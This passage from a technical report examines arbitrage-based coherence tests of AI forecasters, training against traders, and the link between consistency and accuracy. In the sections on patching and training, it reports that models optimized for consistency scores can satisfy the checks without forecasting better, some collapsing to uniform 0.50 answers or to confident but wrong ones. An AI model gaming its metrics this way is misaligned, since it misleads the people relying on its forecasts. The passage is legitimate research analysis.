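The correlations Paleka and colleagues found depend heavily on the check and the source of the questions. In the table below, a positive correlation means that forecasters with higher logarithmic arbitrage scores tended to be less accurate. The last column follows from the definitions of the checks and isn't from their paper.

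| Check | Correlation with Brier score, platforms | Correlation with Brier score, news | o1-mini failures, platforms / news | Does answering 50% to everything pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% / 52% | Yes |
| A and a paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% / 53% | Yes |
| A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% / 18% | Yes |
| "A and B" against A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% / 23% | Yes |
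| "A or B" against A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% / 48% | Yes |
| A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" together | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% / 57% | Yes |
| "A or B" as A plus "B without A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% / 63% | No |
| A, "B if A", and "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% / 66% | No |
| The same with a third event | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% / 54% | No |
| A as the average of its forecasts given B and given not-B | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% / 45% | Yes |

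On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations are the only three that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50 percent. This may be why they track accuracy better, since a forecaster that moves towards 50 percent when it knows little becomes less accurate but can still pass the other seven. The pattern is less clear on the platform questions, where one of the three, the check that splits "A or B" into two parts, has a correlation of only 0.20.

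The figure of 0.92 is also the highest of 40 correlations (ten checks, each with two scores on two sets of questions), so it probably overstates the relationship. The correlation does persist on both sets for the two conditional checks. All ten checks combined had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the forecasters' Brier scores, compared with 0.55 and 0.38 for error rates on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation reflects better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

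Coherence tests can also cover questions that nobody can yet score for accuracy. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve in 2028. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies these checks to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Its average logarithmic score on paraphrases was 0.030, about the score for assigning a claim a probability of 0.50 in one wording and 0.67 in another. Training on forecasting questions improved this to 0.020 but worsened the score on negation. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 at all three horizons, more than three times the figure for the next day's return.

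### Questions with logical links

When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and added 16 questions about both together, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024. That increase is larger than the total profit in the one-stock test. But adding questions can never lower the guaranteed profit, so this comparison doesn't show that linking the stocks caused the increase.

They therefore compared lists of equal length. Each list had eight questions, four of which asked for the probability that stock A's return would fall in each of four ranges. In the linked lists, the other four questions paired one range for stock A with each range for stock B, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of that range for A. In the dispersed lists, each of the four paired questions used a different range for A, so no such sum applied. The profit was about 0.001 higher on the linked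 lists, and about 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

The sum rule in the two-stock lists involves five probabilities. A trader limited to three propositions could profit if a joint event had a higher probability than one of its parts, but it couldn't exploit a small error in the sum. The ten checks of Paleka and colleagues would also miss such an error, because none uses more than four questions.

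### Wording, context and separate conversations

Andrews and Sarkar also tried adding a short note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". They report significant increases in incoherence for six of the seven notes, the largest about tenfold. The notes with the biggest effects included one saying that someone's gut feeling was "around 70%" and one expressing optimism. The same note accompanied all 14 questions, so the answers should still have been consistent with one another, even if someone's optimism is weak evidence about a stock.

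A calculation that isn't in the paper shows how easily a note could do this. Suppose mentioning 70 percent moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. If the prices of a claim and its negation used to add up to 1, they will then add up to 1.04, whatever the individual prices were. The trader sells half a ticket on each and makes 0.02, ten times the average profit without the note.

Relevant information didn't reliably help either. Adding a count of how many past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but naming the company made them slightly less coherent and adding a news headline made them much less coherent. Instructions to count the past returns in each range, start from those proportions and then apply judgement also raised the arbitrage profit considerably, although the procedure is sensible.

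The profit fell most when the model was given all 14 questions at once. It dropped almost to zero, and what remained was about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement in one query also lowered the profit, but pairing loosely related events raised it.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast for public events. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B on 30 groups of questions: ten claims with their negations, ten pairs of equivalent wordings, and ten series of six increasingly demanding thresholds. When each question went to a separate chat, more than half of the groups contained a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and question type. When the whole group went to one chat, the rate dropped to 10 percent for Gemini and to one group in 30 for Gemma.

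Some individual prices are very inconsistent. In separate chats, Gemini gave a probability of 0.35 that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and 0.88 that it would not. It gave a probability of 0.60 that Russia would control at least 70 percent of the Donbas by a certain date, and 0.80 that it would control at least 75 percent by then.

The overall rates are harder to interpret, because Filbry and colleagues count any difference as a violation, however small. A series of six thresholds also contains 15 pairs, any of which can be in the wrong order. And some of their "equivalent" questions aren't quite equivalent. One pair is about whether federal courts will "block" or "strike down" certain postal voting restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's prices of 0.70 and 0.60 could be coherent, although the researchers list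 them as a violation.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, for similar faults. The test used 600 groups of propositions on subjects such as capital cities, mountain heights and invented objects. The models answered yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and by numbered choice in Russian. The trader could combine bets on two or three propositions under a listed rule, or bet on a single proposition using its prices from two of these formats.

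The plan, made before the run, was to abandon the project if the median profit within a format was below 0.05 for every model. The medians for all four models were below that, ranging from 0.000 to 0.024. A later analysis of the same data showed that most of the profit came from negation and from changes of format, which the median did not reflect. A trader who compared each proposition's price in the Russian yes-or-no format with its price in the English format could make an average of 0.151 from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 0.021 from the 3-billion one, 0.064 from the 7-billion one, and 0.070 from SmolLM3-3B. These patterns are weaker evidence than a result that the plan had predicted, because the search for them came after the planned test had failed.

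The largest model's errors were concentrated in a few subjects. On negations and paraphrases, the median profit was zero for questions about capitals, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. Two equal bets like these can guarantee a profit of at most 0.50, so a median of 0.48 means the model was usually close to certain of contradictory answers.

A low profit can also mislead, because a forecaster that answers "yes" with complete confidence to everything passes any check on paraphrases and the check that "A and B" is no more probable than A. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and the preprint concludes that part of its apparent coherence came from unwarranted confidence of this kind. SmolLM3-3B didn't follow this pattern, since it was more confident about real subjects than about invented ones.

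Measurement errors can also look like incoherence. In the first run of this experiment, the program misread the Cyrillic letter labelling one option as the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some answers. A filter for invalid answers missed the error, but implausibly large profits between formats exposed it. The later analysis left out the numbered-choice format because it agreed so poorly with the other two.

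### Chance variation and lasting inconsistency

Whether an inconsistency recurs or is random variation matters for the trader standard. Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence on stock returns. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times, and 95 percent of the answers were identical every time. Averaging the five answers reduced the arbitrage profit only modestly.

Chance explains more of the inconsistency for GPT-5.1 with web search. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs, their combined measure of inconsistency for negations and sets of alternatives fell by 42 percent, and violations in the chains of events fell by 53 percent. If chance alone had caused the errors in the sums, averaging ten runs should have cut the typical error by about two thirds and the squared error by 90 percent. A good part of the inconsistency therefore seems to be stable across runs.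 Filbry and colleagues also sampled answers with some randomness but didn't report averages, so chance may account for some of the violations they found.

The studies don't discuss whether the same trading rule would keep working on new questions, but their designs allow a partial answer. The program Andrews and Sarkar use to solve their linear program is a trading rule. It doesn't depend on the answers, and it found an average profit against each of the 15 models over 100 stock-days. The bets it chose could differ each day, and the paper doesn't report whether certain bets won repeatedly.

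*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* compares formats with an even simpler rule, which buys a claim in the format with the lower price and sells it in the other. Each probability comes directly from the model's distribution over possible answers, so random sampling can't explain the gaps. The rule made more than 0.25 on a quarter of the propositions for the smallest model and on 13 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

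### Forecasts that drift predictably

A forecaster whose prices are consistent with each other at every moment can still lose money if those prices change in a predictable direction. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested for such changes in two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row with its earlier answers visible. A coherent model's probabilities may shift in response to its earlier answers, but the shifts should average to zero over many such sequences.

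In the case Kim and colleagues plot, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers it had given independently beforehand removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for coherence but don't prove it, and that reducing the drift didn't always improve calibration.

Suppose an option's average probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60 over the first five answers. A trader who buys at the start and sells after the fifth answer makes 0.10 on average, but can lose money in any one sequence. The opportunity in that conversation ends once the probabilities settle, though a new question offers another. The trader must also know which way the price will move. Anyone with a copy of the model could find out by running the sequence many times in advance, but this takes far more computation than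 adding up two prices.

*Martingale Score* (2025) tests a rule that is easier to check, which is that a coherent reasoner's starting belief should not predict how that belief will change. The test fits a straight line predicting the change in a model's belief from its starting belief. For a coherent reasoner, the slope is zero. A positive slope means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. A trader could then expect to profit by favouring expensive claims over cheap ones, without knowing anything about the subject.

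Filbry and colleagues tested whether models update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. In one test, a model tried to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They used the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal to calculate what it should believe after several answers. With reasoning off, the beliefs of all five models soon moved far from the calculated ones. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

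Their second test supplied all the necessary probabilities. In one example about four invented proteins, Bayes' rule gave the leading candidate a probability of 0.967. Gemma gave it 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with reasoning, so Gemma could correct its error with more computation.

### The cost of finding a book

None of these studies measured how much computation a trader needs to find a profitable set of bets. Most of the Dutch books they reported must take very little computation to find once the related questions are side by side. Even the largest list that Andrews and Sarkar used, with 248 events over four days, is a small problem for a laptop. The tests therefore show that a trader can exploit some of AI forecasters' inconsistencies with little computation, but they can't show how many more a longer search would find.

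Finding logically related questions also takes work that the profit figures leave out. Yuan and colleagues used one model to write the related questions and another check to reject faulty ones. The check rejected one of 1,581 proposed negations but 35 of 404 proposed sets of alternatives, so sets of alternatives are evidently harder to write correctly. Paleka and colleagues had a language model rate 2,000 combinations of questions for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check that combined several questions. A trader who started with a forecaster's unsorted answers would have to do similar work before placing a bet.

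The answers that Andrews and Sarkar collected could partly show how hard it is to find a profitable set of trades. One could limit the trader to two tickets, then three, then four, and see how much of the profit remains. If a trader with two tickets could make most of the 0.199 from Mistral Small 3.2, anybody could find that model's main fault by comparing pairs of prices. Timing the search would measure the difficulty better than counting tickets.

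The grouping experiment gives a rough idea of what it would take to avoid these particular books. GPT-OSS-120B produced almost perfectly coherent forecasts when it received all 14 questions in a single query, without any outside program to correct it. It had enough computing power to make its answers agree, but in separate sessions it had no access to the other questions or its answers to them.

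## Why freedom from arbitrage does not imply accuracy

A forecaster's answers can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Arbitrage scores don't detect this kind of error because they include only profit that a trader makes in every possible outcome. The logical induction criterion also includes profit that depends on the facts, as long as the trader's possible losses stay limited, so under this criterion a trader can exploit a forecaster for being wrong as well as for contradicting itself.

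### Certain profit and profit at limited risk

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.50 to every question. It passes the checks on negation and rewording, with an arbitrage score of zero on both. Its probabilities on 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions are also coherent, because they are the same as those for heads on 100 independent tosses of a fair coin.

Now suppose that 35 of the 100 questions resolve yes, and that a trader had estimated 35 percent beforehand. The questions resolve one at a time. Before each one, the trader spends 30 percent of its money on "no" tickets, which cost 0.50 each. If the answer is no, the trader's money grows by a factor of 1.3. If the answer is yes, the trader keeps 0.7 of it. After 65 noes and 35 yeses, in any order, the trader has

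1.3⁶⁵ × 0.7³⁵ ≈ 97

times what it started with, and it could never have lost more than that starting sum.

The profit wasn't certain, though. The trader would have finished about 27 percent ahead with 42 yes answers, but it would have lost about a third of its money with 43 and more than 99 percent with 50.

This example follows a general staking rule. If the forecaster's price is p and the trader's own estimate is q, the trader's money is multiplied by q/p after a yes and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a no. Over the whole series, the trader's money is multiplied by the probability the trader gave to the actual answers, divided by the probability the forecaster gave to them. The logarithm of that ratio, about 4.6 here, is the difference between their total logarithmic scores, so the trader makes money exactly when its estimates are more accurate than the forecaster's by that measure.

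The trader doesn't need a good initial estimate. If it started at 0.50 and followed Laplace's rule, it would end with about 11 times its starting money, again whatever the order of the answers. If similar questions kept coming and 35 percent of them kept resolving yes, the trader's money would grow without limit, and the forecaster would fail the criterion.

The same kind of bet can test calibration on a finite record. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) describes a bettor whose capital measures the evidence that a series of forecasts is miscalibrated. The test rejects calibration by the same rule that Reason and colleagues use for coherence, so a 97-fold gain is enough to reject at about the 1 percent level.

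Betting can also expose errors that cancel out overall. Suppose that 40 of the 50 questions about economics resolve yes, but only 10 of the 50 about sport do. The forecaster who always says 0.50 looks perfectly calibrated, since 50 of the 100 questions resolve yes, yet a trader with estimates of 0.80 for economics and 0.20 for sport would multiply its money by more than 200 million. *Bet on Features* (2026) develops tests of this kind for forecasts of quantiles, such as the level that a price has a 90% chance of staying below. A tester who rejects calibration for one feature of the questions has also rejected calibration for the full set of features, and knows where the forecaster goes wrong.

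These tests are fair only if the forecaster can revise its prices as answers arrive. Suppose all 100 questions depend on who wins one election. A forecaster with no idea who will win can sensibly price each of them at 0.50. If those prices stay fixed, a trader that sees the first answer can work out the other 99 and double its money 99 times. If an AI forecaster has to post all its prices at once, the trader should have to place all its bets at once too.

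### The forecaster who is certain and wrong

A forecaster who always says 0.50 can become exploitable when the set of events is larger. In the stock-return test, the four ranges would each get 0.50, for a total of 2. A trader who sold a quarter of a ticket on each would take in 0.50 and pay out 0.25. The guaranteed profit of 0.25 would be larger than the profit available against any of the 15 models in the test.

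A forecaster that is certain of a single outcome is coherent whatever questions it is asked, because its probabilities describe a possible world. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is sure every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* makes the same point with a coherent flat-earther.

A limited-risk trader can easily profit from a forecaster who is certain of a yes on each of 100 questions. "No" tickets then cost nothing, and a trader who takes one on each question collects 65 dollars when 35 resolve yes. This forecaster has an arbitrage score of zero on these questions, as do forecasters who always say 0.50 or always say 0.35, but its Brier score is 0.65, compared with 0.25 and 0.2275 for the other two.

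Even the limited-risk profit criterion measures accuracy only relative to what a trader can work out. Someone who gives 0.50 to each toss of a fair coin also has a Brier score of 0.25, but no trader can expect to do better. The 0.50 forecasts in the earlier example fail the criterion because a simple program can improve on them.

### Patching a forecaster

More coherent models tend to be more accurate, but this doesn't show that making a model more coherent would improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried making GPT-4o-mini more coherent with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, the program also asks the model a related question, such as the negation. It treats the two probabilities as prices in the logarithmic market, works out where a trader would move them, and returns the new price for the original question. For example, if the model gives 0.80 to a claim and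 0.40 to its negation, the program returns about 0.71 for the claim.

ArbitrageForecaster's answers can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to a claim, 0.60 to a rewording of it, and 0.70 to a rewording of the rewording. ArbitrageForecaster combines 0.50 and 0.60 to give about 0.55 for the claim, and combines 0.60 and 0.70 to give about 0.65 for the first rewording. Applying ArbitrageForecaster to its own output should narrow the gap between these answers, so Paleka and colleagues tried up to four rounds.

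Each round of patching made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used. The gain was largest for the negation check and smallest for the one that compares a forecast with the weighted average of two conditional forecasts. But the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on the other checks. Paleka and colleagues conclude that a model trained on consistency scores could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better.

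### Training against a trader

In the first experiment in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a control version of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned only to answer factual questions correctly. Another version had the same training plus a penalty equal to the profit of the best trader limited to pairs of prices. The trader could bet on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two formats.

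The penalty made the model more consistent, as intended. The median profit from negation on new material fell from 0.237 before training to 0.003 after it. But in two of the four runs, the model no longer did better than chance on questions that require chaining comparisons, such as working out that A is taller than C because A is taller than B and B is taller than C. The preprint identifies two kinds of collapse, which correspond to the two coherent but useless forecasters described above. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.50. In the other, its answers were extreme and agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

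The model was learning facts throughout, but nothing rewarded accuracy on the claims the trader was betting on. A second experiment added a squared-error term for those claims wherever their truth was known, and cut the weight on the trader's profit to less than a third of its former value. Eight of ten runs then met the preprint's standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The median negation profit was 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts averaged 0.848, slightly higher than the control runs' 0.832.

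The accuracy term may not fully explain why the model kept its accuracy in the second experiment. The researcher also saved whichever version of the model did best during training on a combined measure of accuracy and consistency, which would help to avoid a collapse. The lower weight on profit was probably not essential, since four further runs at the original weight also kept their accuracy. When the researcher used the new settings on the 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs collapsed. Small changes to the weights prevented this in four later runs.

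An accuracy term doesn't produce consistency by itself either. In the first experiment, the control model's accuracy on facts rose from 0.553 to 0.862, but its median negation profit also rose, from 0.237 to 0.331. In a later experiment, training with the squared-error term but no trader gave an average profit between formats of 0.137, no better than the control's 0.116. Adding the trader reduced it to 0.041.

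A model can also get a low arbitrage score without any training against a trader if it is highly confident in nearly all its answers. This partly explains the original 7-billion-parameter model's low score. Even on the type of question where that model was least confident, about nine in ten of its answers were below roughly 5 percent or above roughly 95 percent.

### Training on outcomes

A model can also become more consistent when it is trained only for accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes reinforcement learning on about 52,000 questions made from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The training rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but not consistency. On the checks that Paleka and colleagues built from questions resolving by 2028, Qwen3-8B's average logarithmic arbitrage score fell from 0.031 to 0.026 after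 this training.

That is a reduction of about 15 percent, though the paper's main text gives 44 percent. The frequentist score, which allows for chance variation, improved by only 4 percent. Nine of the ten arbitrage scores improved, with the one for "A and B" falling by 75 percent, but the score for negation rose from 0.043 to 0.063.

Andrews cites this result as evidence that training on outcomes can reduce arbitrage without targeting it. Arbitrage did fall on average, but performance on the negation check, perhaps the simplest one, got worse, as it did in the control runs of *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. A forecaster can become less consistent as it becomes more accurate, even though one that was right about everything would have to be coherent.

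### The projection theorem

Mathematics gives a reason to expect coherence to help accuracy. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for any incoherent list of forecasts, some coherent list has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No list has a lower total penalty than a coherent list in every possible outcome. The theorem covers the Brier score and every other continuous scoring rule under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that this condition is optimal.

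For squared error, the better list is the nearest coherent one, the point p* in the geometric proof of de Finetti's theorem. Replacing the original forecasts p with p* is called projection. No world w lies on p's side of the hyperplane through p*, so the lines from p* to p and from p* to w meet at a right angle or wider. It follows that

|p − w|² ≥ |p − p*|² + |p* − w|².

If w is the actual world, the left side is the total squared error of the original forecasts, and the last term is the total squared error of the projected ones. Projection therefore reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance between p and p*.

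A forecaster doesn't need to know every logical relation to benefit. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* extends the result to projection onto any closed convex set that contains all the coherent lists, such as the set of lists that satisfy a few simple rules. Suppose a forecaster prices each of the ten possible values of an uncomputed digit of pi at 0.12. The forecaster can lower each price to 0.10 without calculating the digit, which reduces the total squared error from 0.904 to 0.900.

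This is a good argument for correcting incoherent forecasts, but the gain can be very small. If the prices of a claim and its negation add up to 1.04, projection moves each by 0.02 and reduces their total squared error by 0.0008. For any list, projection's guaranteed improvement per question is at most the square of the guaranteed profit per question, because moving every price by no more than that profit can make the list coherent. GPT-OSS-120B's average guaranteed profit is 0.002, which gives a limit of 0.000004 per question, while Brier scores are about 0.2. Mistral Small 3.2's average is roughly 0.20, which gives a limit of 0.04.

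The theorem also covers only the total over all the linked questions. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 percent and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 percent. Projection moves both to 0.45. If the true chances are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and projection made it worse. The total still improves, because the second forecast gains more than the first loses, but someone who needed only the first forecast is worse off.

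Yuan and colleagues reduced the Brier score of GPT-5.1's forecasts by 2.79 percent, from 0.1517 to 0.1474, by applying exact projection. They scored only the original questions, but projection adjusted those forecasts jointly with the forecasts on related questions that Claude had written, so the theorem didn't guarantee any improvement. GPT-5.1 was also less accurate on the negated questions than on the originals, with a Brier score of 0.176. Projection treats all forecasts as equally reliable, so it may have pulled some of the better ones towards worse ones.

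A model that reads the reasoning behind each forecast can identify which forecasts are more reliable. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise each forecast after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning on the whole group of related questions. This reduced the Brier score by 9.32 percent and the measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.67 percent, about as much as with projection.

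Most of the gain in accuracy doesn't seem to have come from consistency. When Yuan and colleagues removed the consistency reward from training, the forecasts were much less consistent, but the Brier score still fell by 9.69 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 9.32 percent fall with the reward. When they replaced the related questions with ten separate answers to the same question, the score fell by 8.88 percent.

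GPT-5.1 was also given each group of questions with the initial forecasts and the logical constraints, but without the original reasoning, and asked to revise the forecasts to fit. The new forecasts satisfied every constraint, but their Brier score was 3.98 percent worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns particular coherent lists of forecasts, such as the one nearest the original, because many other lists also satisfy the constraints.

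Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.80 to A and 0.30 to not-A. Projection changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, which reduces the total squared error by 0.005 whichever is true. Changing both to 0.50 also removes the arbitrage, but if A is true it raises the total squared error from 0.13 to 0.50. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* uses the theorem to argue that a penalty on arbitrage doesn't conflict with accuracy at the optimum. But the penalty is zero both for 0.75 and 0.25 and for 0.50 and 0.50, so it can't alone steer a model towards the more accurate pair.

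## Which errors of an AI forecaster would be excused or condemned

An arbitrage score counts every guaranteed profit against the forecaster, whatever its cause. The trader standard is more selective, because it counts a profit only if a trader with limited computing time could go on making it. To apply that idea to a finite record of forecasts, a tester can ask four questions about each error:

1. Does the tester supply the logical link between the forecasts, or could a trader find it cheaply?
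2. Does the error recur on new questions, so that a trading rule stated beforehand keeps winning?
3. Could the forecaster have found the error with its own computing budget?
4. Is the profit larger than random variation in the answers would produce?

An error is condemned only if all four answers are yes. Recurrence replaces the criterion's requirement of unlimited profit, which no finite record can show. The questions about links and budgets replace its polynomial time limit, which restricts nobody on a single list of forecasts. The criterion has no equivalent of the allowance for random variation. The questions and the verdicts below are this report's own application of the standard and don't come from the works on AI forecasters.

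| Error | Link given or cheap to find? | Recurs under a rule stated beforehand? | Within the forecaster's budget? | Exceeds noise? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and not-A both at 0.60, on pair after pair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Condemned |
| Steady shift caused by rewording or irrelevant context | Yes, if the wording carries no information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Condemned |
| Random variation between runs | Yes | No | Partly, by averaging | No | Excused |
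| Four possible last digits of a hard-to-factor number's smallest prime factor, at 0.25 each | No | No | No | Only for someone who can factor | Excused |
| The same four digits, with prices adding up to 1.30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Condemned |
| Contradiction spread over many questions | Depends on the search | Yes, if one method keeps finding it | Depends on the search | Usually | Condemned if cheap to find |
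| Link that depends on a parliamentary rule | Only if the forecaster has the rule | Yes | Yes, given the rule | Yes | Condemned given the rule, otherwise an error of fact |
| Single unrepeated slip | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Excused |
| Forecasts that drift predictably | Yes | Yes, if the direction is the same each time | Usually | Yes, after correcting for noise | Condemned |

The standard clearly condemns the pair at 0.60, since a trader can find the error just by adding two prices and can do the same with the next pair.

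### Noise and bias

Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability on average for either of two wordings of a question, but each answer has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. A trader who sees both answers buys half a ticket at the lower price and sells half a ticket at the higher one, which guarantees a profit of half the gap between them. The difference between the answers has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028. Its average size, ignoring its sign, is about 0.80 times that, or 0.023, so the average guaranteed profit is about 0.011. This forecaster has no bias, yet its average loss is more than five times that of GPT-OSS-120B in the stock-return test.

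If the trader must choose a side before seeing the answers, say by always buying the first wording and selling the second, it gains nothing on average, because the first wording is priced higher half the time.

If the forecaster is instead biased, so that the second wording raises its answers by 0.04 on average, the same trader makes an average of 0.02 per pair, though it still loses on about 8 percent of pairs. Over 25 fresh pairs, the standard error of the trader's average profit is about 0.003, so a tester can easily distinguish 0.02 from zero. Averaging ten runs of each wording would cut the profit from pure noise to below 0.004 but leave the profit from bias at about 0.02.

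Strictly applied, the logical induction criterion would also rule out noise that continued forever. The trader who compares A with "not not A" sees the day's prices before ordering and earns the square of the gap between them. With these errors, the trader earns an average of 0.0008 a day and never has a losing day. Noise could be excused on the grounds that a language model's answer is a single draw and the next session will produce another, so a trader who must order before the answer appears can't choose the cheaper one. This excuse would not hold if a company posted sampled answers as standing offers, because traders could then choose among them.

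Noise also makes forecasts less accurate, because it adds its variance to the expected Brier score. The increase is only 0.0004 for a standard deviation of 0.02, but 0.0225 for one of 0.15. A tester who excuses noise when judging coherence will therefore still see its effect in the accuracy scores.

Studies of the advice that models give have compared bias with noise in a similar way. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on choices with the same probabilities, framed as either gains or losses. Changing the frame altered the answers substantially more than repeating the same prompt did. The models favoured risk more under the loss frame, and this shift was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20 percent as when it was 80 percent. On average, the shift was just as large with conversational prompts as with fixed templates. Advice can't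 be traded, but a trader could state a rule like this in advance.

*Framing Matters* (2026) measures noise by how often paraphrasing flips a model's decision. Two of its three kinds of reframing flipped decisions more often than paraphrasing did, by about 21 and 9 percentage points on average. The third, more vivid narration, had no effect beyond this baseline. The baseline favors the models because it would count a steady bias as noise, such as always giving a higher answer to one paraphrase than to another.

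### Hard problems and easy sums

The smallest prime factor of the earlier number, which is thousands of digits long and which nobody can factor, must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. If the forecaster prices each digit at 0.25, only someone who knows the factor can be sure of a profit, so the prices are excused. If it prices each digit at 0.325, a trader who doesn't know the factor can sell one ticket on each for a total of 1.30, pay out 1 on the correct digit and keep 0.30. The difficulty of factoring doesn't excuse these prices, because the forecaster only had to notice that exactly one of the four claims is true.

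Prices of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 fall between these cases. They add up to 1, so a trader who can't factor the number has no sure profit. But if the forecaster kept using these prices for new numbers, and the four digits came up equally often, a trader who always sold the first ticket would make 0.15 per number on average. This habit fails the criterion, but a test for guaranteed profit wouldn't detect it unless the tester factored the numbers.

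A contradiction can involve a hundred claims and still be easy to find, as in the ring of lamps. Election forecasts are a more ordinary case. Suppose a forecaster gives a party's chance of winning each of the 650 seats in Britain's House of Commons, one seat at a time, and the chances add up to 340. The forecaster separately puts the party's expected number of seats at 326. A trader can sell a ticket on every seat, each paying $1 if the party wins that seat, for $340 in total, and buy a contract that pays $1 per seat won for $326. The payouts cancel and the trader keeps $14. The trader needs at least 327 of the seat prices to guarantee a profit this way, but it only has to add them up. A forecaster that makes this kind of mistake at every election is condemned.

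The exam timetable is the opposite case, because checking whether the trader's sale is sure to win can require a very long search. Most contradictions involving many questions probably lie between these extremes, where the verdict depends on how long the trader's program took compared with the forecaster's own budget.

### Links that depend on facts about the world

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.30 to "the bill becomes law this session" and 0.20 to "the upper house approves the bill this session". In the United States, a bill can't become law without passing the Senate, so the first probability is too high or the second is too low. In Britain, the Parliament Acts let the House of Commons enact some bills without the consent of the House of Lords, so the same two probabilities could be coherent.

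In the classical theory, these prices are never open to a Dutch book on logical grounds alone, because a country could have had a different constitution. The logical induction criterion is more flexible, because the deductive process can output the rule, after which no plausible world violates it. A tester can do the same by stating the rule in the question. A forecaster that still gives 0.30 and 0.20 has then made an ordinary error of implication. If the question leaves the rule out, the forecaster may not know how the legislature works, and a test of accuracy should measure that.

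A tester who asks the forecaster to price the rule does not have to guess what it knows. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.99 to "if the bill becomes law this session, the upper house approves it this session". A trader can then use the bet from Nilsson's example, selling one ticket on the bill becoming law and one on the rule, and buying one on the upper house's approval. The trader takes in 0.30 + 0.99 − 0.20 = 1.09 and pays out at most 1, so it is sure of at least 0.09, or 0.03 per unit of stake. A forecaster that gave the rule only 0.85 would be coherent. Its doubt about the constitution would explain why it priced the bill becoming law above the upper house's approval, and the tester could then score that doubt for accuracy.

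### Slips and drifts

The criterion allows any finite number of errors, so a single error doesn't violate it, however large. But it is hard to know that an error is isolated. The tester needs to ask new questions of the same kind rather than repeat the original, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time to one oddly worded question and handle all others well. If 300 new questions produce no further failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Even a lower rate would violate the criterion if it continued forever, so excusing the error on this evidence is a practical judgment. Excusing it also doesn't help a user who relied on the bad forecast.

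The criterion explicitly rules out drift. Suppose a logical inductor will eventually raise the price of each claim on an efficiently computable list to 0.60. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price for the nth claim on day n then can't stay below 0.60 by any fixed margin. They also prove that its price today must approach the price it expects to post later. A forecaster lacks this property if, on question after question, its probability rises over its first five answers.

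Before condemning drift, a tester has to allow for errors in measuring the beliefs. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that such errors bias the test that predicts belief changes from starting beliefs, and that the original version of the test doesn't correct for them. Suppose a model's true beliefs never change and vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.20, while each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A belief that reads too high the first time will usually read lower the second time. The fitted slope is then −0.05² / (0.20² + 0.05²), or about −0.06, so the model appears to overreact. The same bias can hide a real positive slope.

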